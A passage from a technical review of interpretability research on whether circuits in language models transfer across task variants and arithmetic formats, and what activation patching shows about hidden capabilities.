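Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. It also provides the most striking case of a circuit that transfers in only one direction. When Qwen reads a list of eight boxes and has to name the item in the last one, the circuit found on such questions scores 0.93, but the circuit found on questions about the first box scores 0.27. The last-box circuit does transfer to first-box questions, where it scores 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit itself.

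Qwen answered at least 96% of questions correctly for the first, fourth and seventh boxes, so it can find items throughout the list. The first-box circuit omits something the model uses for the last box. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may only partly overlap.

They regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the best evidence for different mechanisms. Replacing names with letters caused failures in both directions in all three models. The remaining name pair compares sentences about three people with sentences that contain an extra clause, and all three entity-binding pairs involve the last box. Some of these failures are narrow. In Qwen, the last-box circuit fell short on fourth-box questions by 0.059, just above the noise floor of 0.053.

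The result for letters is better supported. In GPT-2 small, the researchers also patched every connection directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. On letters, the letter circuit then scored 0.90 and the name circuit 0.62. On names, the name circuit scored 0.94 and the letter circuit 0.65.

Addition had no two-way failures, and its two one-way failures were tiny, with shortfalls of about 0.03 at most, even though the circuits looked quite different. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" shared only 35% of their combined connections (an overlap of 0.35), which is less than in six of the seven pairs that failed in both directions. However, the addition results come from five pairs in one model, and all the prompts used digits, so they don't show what happens when the numbers are spelled out.

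Overlap is hard to interpret because it is far from complete even when the task stays the same. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58, only slightly above the median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

A circuit that works on every version of a task may still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for a single circuit in Llama using a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding.

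| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits are nearly useless on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It mainly combines parts of the other two. Of its connections, 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for everything in the dataset.

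The same thing happened for all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tested with EAP-IG. It happened for seven of nine with EAP, a simpler method that takes the gradient at a single point. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had effectively left out entity binding.

That exception is a particular problem for claims that a model lacks a capability. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging scores over all the prompts may recover only part of a mechanism that the model uses on few of them. A researcher could then see the incomplete circuit fail on those prompts and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability.

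They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. For all seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits divided clearly between the variants. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

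In the mixed-task experiment, Llama's circuits for different tasks scored between −0.17 and 0.55 on each other's prompts. The transferred circuits in the seven pairs that failed both ways still scored between 0.39 and 0.96, so most of these variants probably share a good part of their mechanism.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Finding a different circuit on a second set of prompts doesn't always mean the model is using a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth.

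The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their automated method, ACDC, removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Using three fresh sets of prompts for each condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from the search and the particular prompts. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, which made them look specialised, but circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39.

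To see whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the core of connections that all five conditions shared and added the connections found for only one of them. They measured how much this improved accuracy on that condition and on the others:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the connections' own condition)

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the connections' own condition and by 0.733 on the others, which gives a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, and from 0.94 to 0.99 on a second task, subject-verb agreement. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

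These high figures would mean little if the method always produced them, so Makou and colleagues ran a positive control, a test on a case where they already knew that two mechanisms existed. They built a task in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

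They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, they ablated groups of components. In six of the seven models, removing attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLPs did the opposite. This showed, independently of circuit discovery, that the two rules depended on different parts of the network.

The researchers then applied their usual method to those six models. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct, which makes its failure to find them in the word-frequency experiment much more informative.

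The control doesn't show that the method would work on a large pretrained model in which two mechanisms compete. Each circuit also includes or excludes a connection at every position in the prompt at once, so the method could miss a difference in the positions at which the model uses that connection.

The complete circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words got 92.1% of prompts with more common words right, but circuits found on more common words got only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Circuit size can't explain the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because the circuits in that study all had the same number of connections.

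The two studies are compatible, because a model can copy rare and common words in the same way but may need additional components to find the last item in a list. In both studies, comparing the circuits' connections was a poor substitute for testing each circuit on the other prompts.

### Circuits that unrelated tasks share

Two tasks can also depend on the same components even when they have little in common. Li and Subramani (2026) studied this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and science questions.

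The researchers tested circuits for two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts of the model matter across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half the examples.

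They did this with two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP uses another signal instead of the gradient to pass credit for the output back through the layers.

When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were consistent. The task's circuit typically covered 89% of the parts selected for an individual example with EAP-IG, and 78% with RelP. But the circuits were not very specific, as measured by

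specificity gap = (accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit)

The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. For most tasks, removing another task's circuit was about as harmful as removing the task's own.

A likely reason is that the circuits contain components that almost everything depends on. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were entire MLPs. So if removing an "addition circuit" stops a model from answering science questions, that is poor evidence that the model was using addition to answer them.

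Addition was a partial exception. In a stricter test, Li and Subramani kept only the components selected in every example, then separated those that addition shared with another task from those it didn't. Removing the unshared components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. Removing the unshared components for the other five tasks did not have a similarly task-specific effect.

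Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP, but the task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. A researcher who finds that a neuron-level circuit contributes little on a new prompt should therefore first check how much it contributes on other prompts from the original task.

### Disagreement between discovery methods

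The two methods also produced circuits with different components for the same task. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Sometimes one method finds a good circuit where another finds almost nothing. On the seven variants of the name task in GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits scored between 0.52 and 0.85 on their own variants. EAP circuits of the same size scored below 0.3 on six of the seven, and one scored −0.85, which is worse than ablating everything. Someone who used only EAP could conclude that GPT-2 small had no localised mechanism for a task it usually gets right.

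A claim that a component is "not in the circuit" therefore depends on the search that produced the circuit. Agreement between two methods would strengthen the claim, unless they share a weakness. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, for example, so direct patching is a more independent check on either.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect search might not find a unique circuit. If a model has two connections that can each carry the same information, a small circuit needs only one of them. A method that removes connections one by one will remove whichever it tries first and keep the other.

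This seems to have happened often in the Pythia experiments. When Makou and colleagues repeated the search on new samples from the same frequency band, only 21% to 27% of the connections in the largest model appeared in all three circuits. Yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples' test prompts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. They also found 25 explanations in terms of logic gates that exactly fitted the neurons' activations. Choosing the most accurate circuit could not have settled which explanation was right, because all 85 were perfectly accurate.

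*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a comparable result for language models. Two subnetworks both perform the name task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%. The paper questions whether each function has one privileged mechanism.

None of this proves that a model has many independent ways to do each task, because two circuits might be different samples of one large, redundant mechanism. Makou and colleagues say that their results fit either possibility, and that researchers would need to ablate several circuits in the same model to find out which is true.

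An earlier study, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), tested what remains after removing each of six published circuits. If a circuit contains everything relevant to a task, the score that the rest of the model gets on each prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score. This held for two circuits that researchers had built into artificial models and for a circuit that continues repeated sequences, but not for the circuits for the name task, greater-than, or completing descriptions of computer code.

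Removing GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit therefore left some task-relevant information in the model. This undermines the assumption that the circuit is the model's only mechanism for the task, although the test doesn't show that the remaining components could do the task alone.

### What a circuit implies about a second task

Circuits that fail on prompts where the model succeeds are the clearest warning against inferring that a model lacks a capability. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that predict whether a person or a thing comes next. For example, a person should follow "The victim was examined by the", and a thing should follow "The victim was blinded by the". They found circuits with at least 85% faithfulness in four models.

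These circuits mostly coped when the researchers changed only the sentences or only the expected answers, although Qwen's got just 33% right on the new sentences. When both changed, all four did badly:

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Original circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84% | 47% |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 52% |

GPT-2 small can usually distinguish people from things in these sentences, using components outside the circuit. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that it can't.

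A missing circuit is evidence of a missing ability only if it is less common in models that have the ability than in models that lack it. Rai and colleagues tested only tasks that the models could do reasonably well, yet 100 of the 272 individual transfers (37%) failed, which gives a rough idea of how common failures are when the ability is present. Most of the failed circuits still worked to some extent, so the rate for completely idle circuits would be lower. But nobody can interpret an idle circuit without such an estimate, preferably from the same model and similar prompts.

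Finding a different circuit on the second task is not evidence that the model lacks the capability. If the circuit is faithful and the model answers correctly, the model can do the task on those prompts. It may use a different mechanism to do so, but establishing that requires testing both circuits on both tasks and repeating the search to see how much the circuits vary even when the task stays the same.

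A circuit shared by two tasks doesn't show that the model has the same ability on both, because the shared components may be ones the model uses for nearly every task. Even a specific circuit can be active and produce the wrong answer, as GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit did when the sentence called for an earlier year.

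## Arithmetic in digits and in words

Low activity in a circuit is evidence of failure only if the circuit is more active when the model succeeds. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for arithmetic in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They located the neurons that matter most for sums in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and measured how strongly each model used them on the same sums in words. When a model made little use of them, its answer was nearly always wrong.

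This is the best support for the inference from idle circuits, but it only supports predicting that the model will fail on a problem, which is a much weaker claim than that the model lacks arithmetic.

### The same sums in four formats

The researchers tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems. Each adds or subtracts two or three numbers of two or three digits. The researchers posed every problem in digits, in English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), in Spanish and in Italian ("quarantaquattro più ventidue fa"). All the models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. One worked example in the same format preceded each problem.

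| | Digits | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 87.4% | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the numeric circuit | – | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation between overlap and accuracy, across models | – | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 (not significant) |
| Models in which engagement predicts right answers | – | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

Every model did best with digits. They all did at least as well in English as in Spanish, and at least as well in Spanish as in Italian. The models can evidently add, so the open question is whether they lack the ability to add numbers written as Italian words.

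### How the researchers measured engagement

Attribution patching usually scores components by how much they contribute to the right answer. In a format where the model is mostly wrong, this would identify components that could produce the right answer, but might miss those that produce the answer the model gives. De Varda and colleagues therefore scored components using the model's own answers.

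Suppose a model answers "fifty-six" to "forty-four plus twenty-two" and "twenty-two" to "forty-four minus twenty-two". The first answer is wrong, but the researchers can still measure how strongly the model prefers it on any given prompt:

preference = log P("fifty-six") − log P("twenty-two")

They rescale this preference so that it is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the prompt with the sign flipped, which lets them average over problems and compare formats.

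Attribution patching then scores every MLP neuron by its effect on this preference at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its answer. The top 1% of neurons by average score on the digit problems make up the model's numeric circuit. The researchers describe this circuit as a set of units that the problems engage, and make no claim about what algorithm those units carry out.

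A problem's engagement is the sum of its scores over the neurons in the numeric circuit. An engagement of 0.4 means that, to a linear approximation, copying those neurons' activations from the original prompt into the flipped one should move the model about 40% of the way from the flipped prompt's answer to the original's.

The method can't score a problem if the model gives the same answer to both versions, because there is then no preference to explain. De Varda and colleagues dropped these problems, so their results leave out some of the most complete failures.

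### Low engagement predicts wrong answers

The overlaps in the table are well above chance. An overlap of 0.145 means that the English and numeric circuits share about 25% of their neurons. For Spanish and Italian the figure is 13% to 14%, and for random sets of this size it would be about 1%. In every model, the formats with more overlap had higher accuracy.

Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, although 13 models is a small sample, and larger models may simply have more of both. The Italian correlation of 0.47 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), but this doesn't rule out a link, because most models scored so close to zero in Italian that their accuracy varied little.

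Comparing individual problems is more informative because it holds the model and format fixed. Wherever a model solved at least 30 problems in a format, average engagement was higher on problems it solved than on problems it missed. The median correlation between engagement and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Even at the English median, engagement accounts for only about 14% of the variation in whether a model solves a problem.

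Engagement of the numeric circuit is also a better guide to failure than to success. Accuracy was near zero when engagement was low, and better but still uncertain when it was high, since a model can use the circuit and go wrong for other reasons.

The significance of this result depends on the format. In Italian, the median model fails about 93% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would be right that often without looking inside the model. In English, the median model solves over a third of the problems, so a sign that reliably picks out failures is more informative. Difficulty may also explain part of the link, since a sum of three long numbers could both engage the circuit less and produce more errors.

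To check that these results didn't come from the gradient estimate, de Varda and colleagues actually patched the numeric circuit. They copied its activations from each original prompt into the flipped one and measured how much of the preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, more of it returned on problems the model had solved than on those it hadn't, and the correlation was significant in 32. The correlation was much weaker when they patched random neurons instead.

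### What engagement adds to simpler signals

In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared engagement with four other predictors of a right answer. Two were probes they had trained on 2,000 problems written in digits to tell right answers from wrong ones. The other two were the average log-probability of the answer and the model's output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

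Engagement did at least as well as both probes in all three languages but didn't beat entropy. In English, engagement accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%.

Engagement still added information that the other predictors lacked, and it points to a possible reason for the failure. But a developer who only wants to know which answers to distrust could start with entropy, which doesn't require a circuit.

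The method also depends on finding the circuit from problems the model solves. Using Llama again, de Varda and colleagues built one numeric circuit from 1,600 problems written in digits that the model solved and another from 400 that it got wrong. Engagement with the first circuit correlated with correctness at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For the second, the correlations were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10.

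The researchers conclude that the second circuit has no predictive value. This is slightly too strong, because a correlation of 0.11 over 2,000 problems is unlikely to be chance, and the smaller sample would make that circuit noisier anyway. But if a researcher located an "addition circuit" using sums that the model mostly gets wrong, the circuit's inactivity on other problems would be very weak evidence that the model can't add.

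### Repairing failures by copying activations

If a model fails because a prompt doesn't engage the right neurons, it should succeed when a researcher sets those neurons by hand. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tried this in Llama 3 base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems.

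They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format and kept the ones that ranked highly in all three formats. Ablating these shared neurons badly damaged the models' arithmetic, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The repair experiment had three steps:

1. Find a calculation that the model gets right as code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols.
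2. Save the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the successful prompt.
3. Run the failed prompt again with those activations copied in.

Symbols can serve as the failing format because these models, which were given no worked examples, often did worse with symbols than with code. The smallest model solved 73% of multiplication problems when they were written as code but only 21% when they were written in symbols.

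In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying the activations of about the top 50 neurons in each layer repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, activations copied from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, while those copied from code repaired a more variable share. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

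Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same neurons in every format and that its failures come from the state those neurons are in. On this account, the model could do the arithmetic, but the wording of the failed prompts didn't set it up. The model succeeded at the calculation in the other format, and the neurons that carry it out also work in the middle of a prompt in symbols. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the failed prompts that the model lacked the ability.

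The patch may have supplied the answer itself, so it is less clear how much of the calculation had gone wrong in the failed run. The successful prompt had the same numbers and the same result as the failed one. Most of the shared neurons also seem to track the result. For addition in the largest model, about 79% of the labels the researchers gave them refer to the answer rather than the numbers being added. The patch covered layer 16 to the end of the model, which includes the layers from 19 onwards where a probe could usually read the answer.

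A donor prompt with different numbers would help settle this. If the model then gave the donor's answer, the neurons would be carrying results. Naganna and colleagues include such donors in their design, but they report recovery rates only for matching donors and random neurons. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) similarly distinguishes copying a donor's whole activation state, as Naganna and colleagues did, from transferring only the operation.

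### Separating the set-up from the sum

Other experiments avoid this problem. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) describes patches from problems with letters, such as x and y, into addition problems with numbers. When the letter problem called for multiplication or division, the patch changed the model's prediction to match that operation. A problem in letters has no numerical answer, so the patch can't have supplied one. The model seems to select the operation around layers 13 and 14, then bring in the numbers, and calculate by about layer 18. It could therefore fail on a prompt at the first stage even if the later stages are intact.

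In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) patched in the opposite direction, taking activations from failed prompts to see what the model had already computed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Ablating those neurons cut its accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

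Llama often gets month questions wrong when the interval is long, such as which month is 20 months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from wrongly answered month questions into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

This is much stronger evidence of a hidden ability than a repair with an outside donor, because the sum comes from the failed run itself. It also shows one way that a model can use its arithmetic neurons and still give a wrong answer; another is failing to check a finished sum.

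### Do the two studies of shared neurons conflict?

The two main studies measured different things, and their results seem to disagree. De Varda and colleagues found that the circuits for digits and English words share only about a quarter of their neurons, while Naganna and colleagues describe arithmetic as largely the same at the level of neurons in every format.

| | de Varda and colleagues | Naganna and colleagues |
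|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, from six families | Three, all Llama 3 |
| Formats | Digits and number words in three languages | Symbols, Python code and word problems |
| Problems used to find neurons | Solved and unsolved | Solved only |
| Layers | All | Later layers only |
| Neurons selected | Top 1% across the whole model | Top-ranked in each layer; about 50 were enough for repairs |

The choice of problems probably matters most. The models got most of the problems written in words wrong, so the verbal circuits in the first study largely reflect wrong answers. If a model sometimes guesses without using its arithmetic neurons, those circuits will differ from the numeric one even if the model uses the same neurons whenever it answers correctly.

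When de Varda and colleagues fixed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at 80% in every format, how strongly the model engaged any one format's circuit predicted whether it answered correctly in any other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. They take this as a sign that all four formats use a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. Naganna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

The measured overlap also depends on the cutoff. Naganna and colleagues found the most overlap when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they added lower-ranked ones. A study with a looser cutoff can therefore find less overlap in the same model.

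A third study, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), compared digits with number words directly. It used smaller numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B got 96.0% of the problems right in digits and 85.2% in English words. On the problems written in words, the circuit found on digits had a faithfulness of 0.48, almost as high as the 0.51 of the circuit found on the word versions.

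That is good evidence that the two formats share circuitry when the model succeeds in both, but both circuits recover only about half of the model's performance. Circuits for four language tasks that involve no arithmetic scored 0.25 to 0.30 or slightly above on the same problems, so less of the match is specific to arithmetic than it first appears.

Sharing between languages also varies by layer. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked for the weights that matter for math word problems in English, German, French and Hindi. The sets partly overlapped, with the most overlap in the middle layers and the least in the first and last few. Comparing only the late layers could therefore miss much of what two languages share.

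### Shared numbers on different neurons

A model can also share a representation of number between two formats but store it in different coordinates for each. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, does sums presented as text and as pictures of the same text. For each format, they found a small set of directions in the residual stream that control the answer.

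Reusing one format's directions on the other recovered only 53.2% of the effect of the second format's own directions. After a single rotation and rescaling, recovery rose to 91.4%. A researcher who looked only for identical directions would have missed much of what the two formats share.

Two formats can look alike in late layers just because the model is about to write the same digit. To rule this out, Juan and colleagues, in the same study, removed the directions that the model uses to choose its next digit. The remaining directions still represented the number, and changing them redirected the second digit of the answer in 77.6% of cases. Gemma's shared representation therefore does more than prepare the next token. Naganna and colleagues didn't separate representing the number from preparing the next token, so some of the shared neurons they found may only help write the answer.

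Models seem to represent digits and number words with a common structure. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that the numbers one to nine occupy different regions of a model's activations depending on whether they appear as digits or words, but keep similar positions relative to each other. Yuchi and colleagues could read a number's size along a single direction for both ordinary and scientific notation, with an error of about 2.3% on simple synthetic text. Neither result shows that the model uses this common structure to calculate.

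*Artificial Unintelligence?* (Desai and Pendharkar, 2026) did test its use in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Desai and Pendharkar found separate circuits for moving along seven ordered lists, including weekdays, months and musical notes. The circuits shared few neurons (median overlap 0.122). They disabled one task's neurons while the model did another task, then set those neurons to their activations from the first task.

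This restored much more of the lost performance when both tasks called for the same step, such as two places forward, than when the steps differed. The difference was 0.651 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. The matching donors also landed at about the same point in the cycle, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the step from its result. The intervention repaired damage that the researchers had caused, and they leave open whether such mismatches explain a model's natural errors.

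### Failures that a better prompt can fix

Number words may be hard to set up because they contain arithmetic of their own. "Forty-four" means 40 plus 4, but no symbol marks the addition. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles about the number systems of different languages. The models couldn't solve them consistently unless the puzzle marked the operations explicitly, as in "twenty + three". This is only a possible explanation for the failures in Spanish and Italian, whose common number words are much more familiar than the systems in the puzzles.

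Sometimes a prompt can supply the missing step. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 calculations in 20 other numeral scripts, including Devanagari, Thai and Tamil. Accuracy fell by an average of 66% to 87% in four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Yet when asked only to convert numerals into standard digits, the same models were right 77% to 92% of the time on average. They could usually read the numbers and could calculate in standard digits, but often failed to do both at once.

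Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. Listing which symbol stood for which digit helped most, multiplying the odds of a right answer by about 1.8 in the researchers' statistical model. That closed only part of the gap, since the scripts cut the odds by a factor of 4 to 35. But it turned some failures into successes without changing the language model, so on those problems the ability was "not shown" rather than "not reachable".

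De Varda and colleagues tried only one worked example per format. They didn't ask the models to rewrite the Italian problems in digits before solving them, or copy activations from a digit problem into a failed Italian one. Either test could show that a model can do the Italian sums, and low engagement with the numeric circuit is no reason to expect both to fail.

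## Models that compute a sum but do not check it

A model can do a sum correctly and still accept a wrong answer to it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) documented this in four small language models and traced it to the layers where the models check and add. When the researchers fed activations from a late layer back into an early one, a model that had missed most of the errors began to catch them. The study is a useful test of whether such a repair reveals an existing ability or adds a new one.

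### One wrong number or two

Each prompt gives a word problem and a worked solution, then ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model has to judge the reasoning in the next word. The solution states the sum twice, for example "Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples. So, she has 13 apples in total." Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote eight templates, each adding two one-digit numbers to get a two-digit sum, and inserted wrong numbers between 10 and 19.

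They paired every prompt that contained an error with an error-free version, and counted the pair as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly. A model that always answers "valid" therefore scores 0%, and one that guesses at random on each prompt scores about 25%.

| Planted error | Equation | Final answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
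| In the equation | 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 | 60.5% | 99.0% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| In the final answer | 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 | 59.0% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| The same error in both | 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% | 12.3% | 41.0% |

All four models do much worse when the same wrong number appears in both places, usually because they call the solution valid. Yet they always get the sum right when they complete the equation themselves. The model trained specifically for mathematics is nearly perfect on single errors but the worst of the four when the error appears twice.

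### Heads that compare digits

To find out how the models detect single errors, Bertolazzi and colleagues scored connections with EAP, the simpler gradient method from the circuit-transfer experiments. For each template, they added connections until the circuit's logit difference between "valid" and "invalid" came within 1% of the full model's. Each circuit needed 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

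They then kept the connections that recurred across templates. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this left 245 connections for errors in the equation and 53 for errors in the final answer, with 49 in both sets. Those 49 alone had a faithfulness of about 79% on equation errors and 83% on final-answer errors, so the model seems to use much the same circuit for both.

The circuit includes middle-layer attention heads that the researchers call consistency heads. Qwen reads 13 as two tokens, "1" and "3". When it reaches the final answer, head 2 in layer 12 (of 28) attends strongly to any digit of the equation's result that matches the final answer's digit in the same place. The first digits always match because every number in the experiment starts with 1. The second digits match for 13 and 13, but not for 16 and 13.

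The two written numbers also match when both are 16. A head that only compares them can't distinguish a doubled error from a correct solution, so Bertolazzi and colleagues predicted that the models would miss doubled errors.

The researchers also tested the heads directly. While a model read a doubled error, they replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from a prompt where only the equation was wrong. All four models then caught far more of the errors. For comparison, the researchers patched the same number of random heads. They concluded that the consistency heads control the verdict.

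However, they also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so the multiplied weights are well outside their usual range. The experiment shows that these heads can change the verdict, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

The researchers also found the circuits using only pairs that the model had judged correctly, and such circuits can be poor guides to its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the activations in the rest of the model with their averages, the circuits chose the same name as the full model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. The gap was smaller on some other tasks. In the arithmetic study, the wrong verdicts on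 doubled errors support the digit-matching account independently of the circuits.

### The sum arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues next looked for the circuit that does the addition. They cut the prompts off at the equals sign and compared pairs with different sums. In all four models, the connections that mattered were mainly in the higher layers. Similarly, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads that the researchers patched are in layers 12 and 13.

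This order matters because information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text. A head in layer 12 can read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 22 computed for them. If the model computes the sum only near its top layers, a check in the middle layers can use only the numbers written in the text.

The timing probably isn't the whole explanation. As the theory predicts, Phi-3 Mini was the best of the four models at catching doubled errors, and probes could read the sum most clearly in its middle layers. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math, which caught almost no doubled errors. Having the sum early enough doesn't guarantee that a model compares it with the answer.

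### Back-patching

Back-patching copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one so that the layers between can process it again. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced it for two-step factual questions, where a model may retrieve the first fact in too late a layer to look up the second.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a variant on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual stream in layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result.
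2. Run it again and add the saved vector to the residual stream in layer 1, at the second digit of the result.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual.

Accuracy on doubled errors rose from about 12% to about 93%. Unlike ordinary back-patching, the method adds the vector to what was there instead of overwriting it, and moves the vector one token along.

That shift may be why the patch works. After reading "5 + 8 = 1", Qwen is about to predict the next digit, so its late layers should contain a 3. The patch puts this information at the position where the prompt has a 6. The consistency heads could then detect a mismatch that the prompt's text alone doesn't contain.

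The same kind of patch greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 Mini but improved Llama 3.2 only modestly. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of their method. Another possible reason is that Llama represents 13 as a single token, so it is never partway through the number and about to produce the correct second digit.

Back-patching doesn't always help, and it can lower accuracy. *Racing Thoughts* (2024), which tested it on words with several meanings in Gemma 2, reports that copying late activations into the earliest layers regularly lowered accuracy. Searching for the best pair of layers separately for each question improved performance by more than 30%, but no single pair came close to that. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that when the patch was repeated up to ten times in models that process images, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination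 of model and task. This was probably because the activations became less and less like those the model had learned to use. If back-patching fails to bring out a capability, the cause may be a bad patch rather than a missing capability.

### Does the patch supply the ability?

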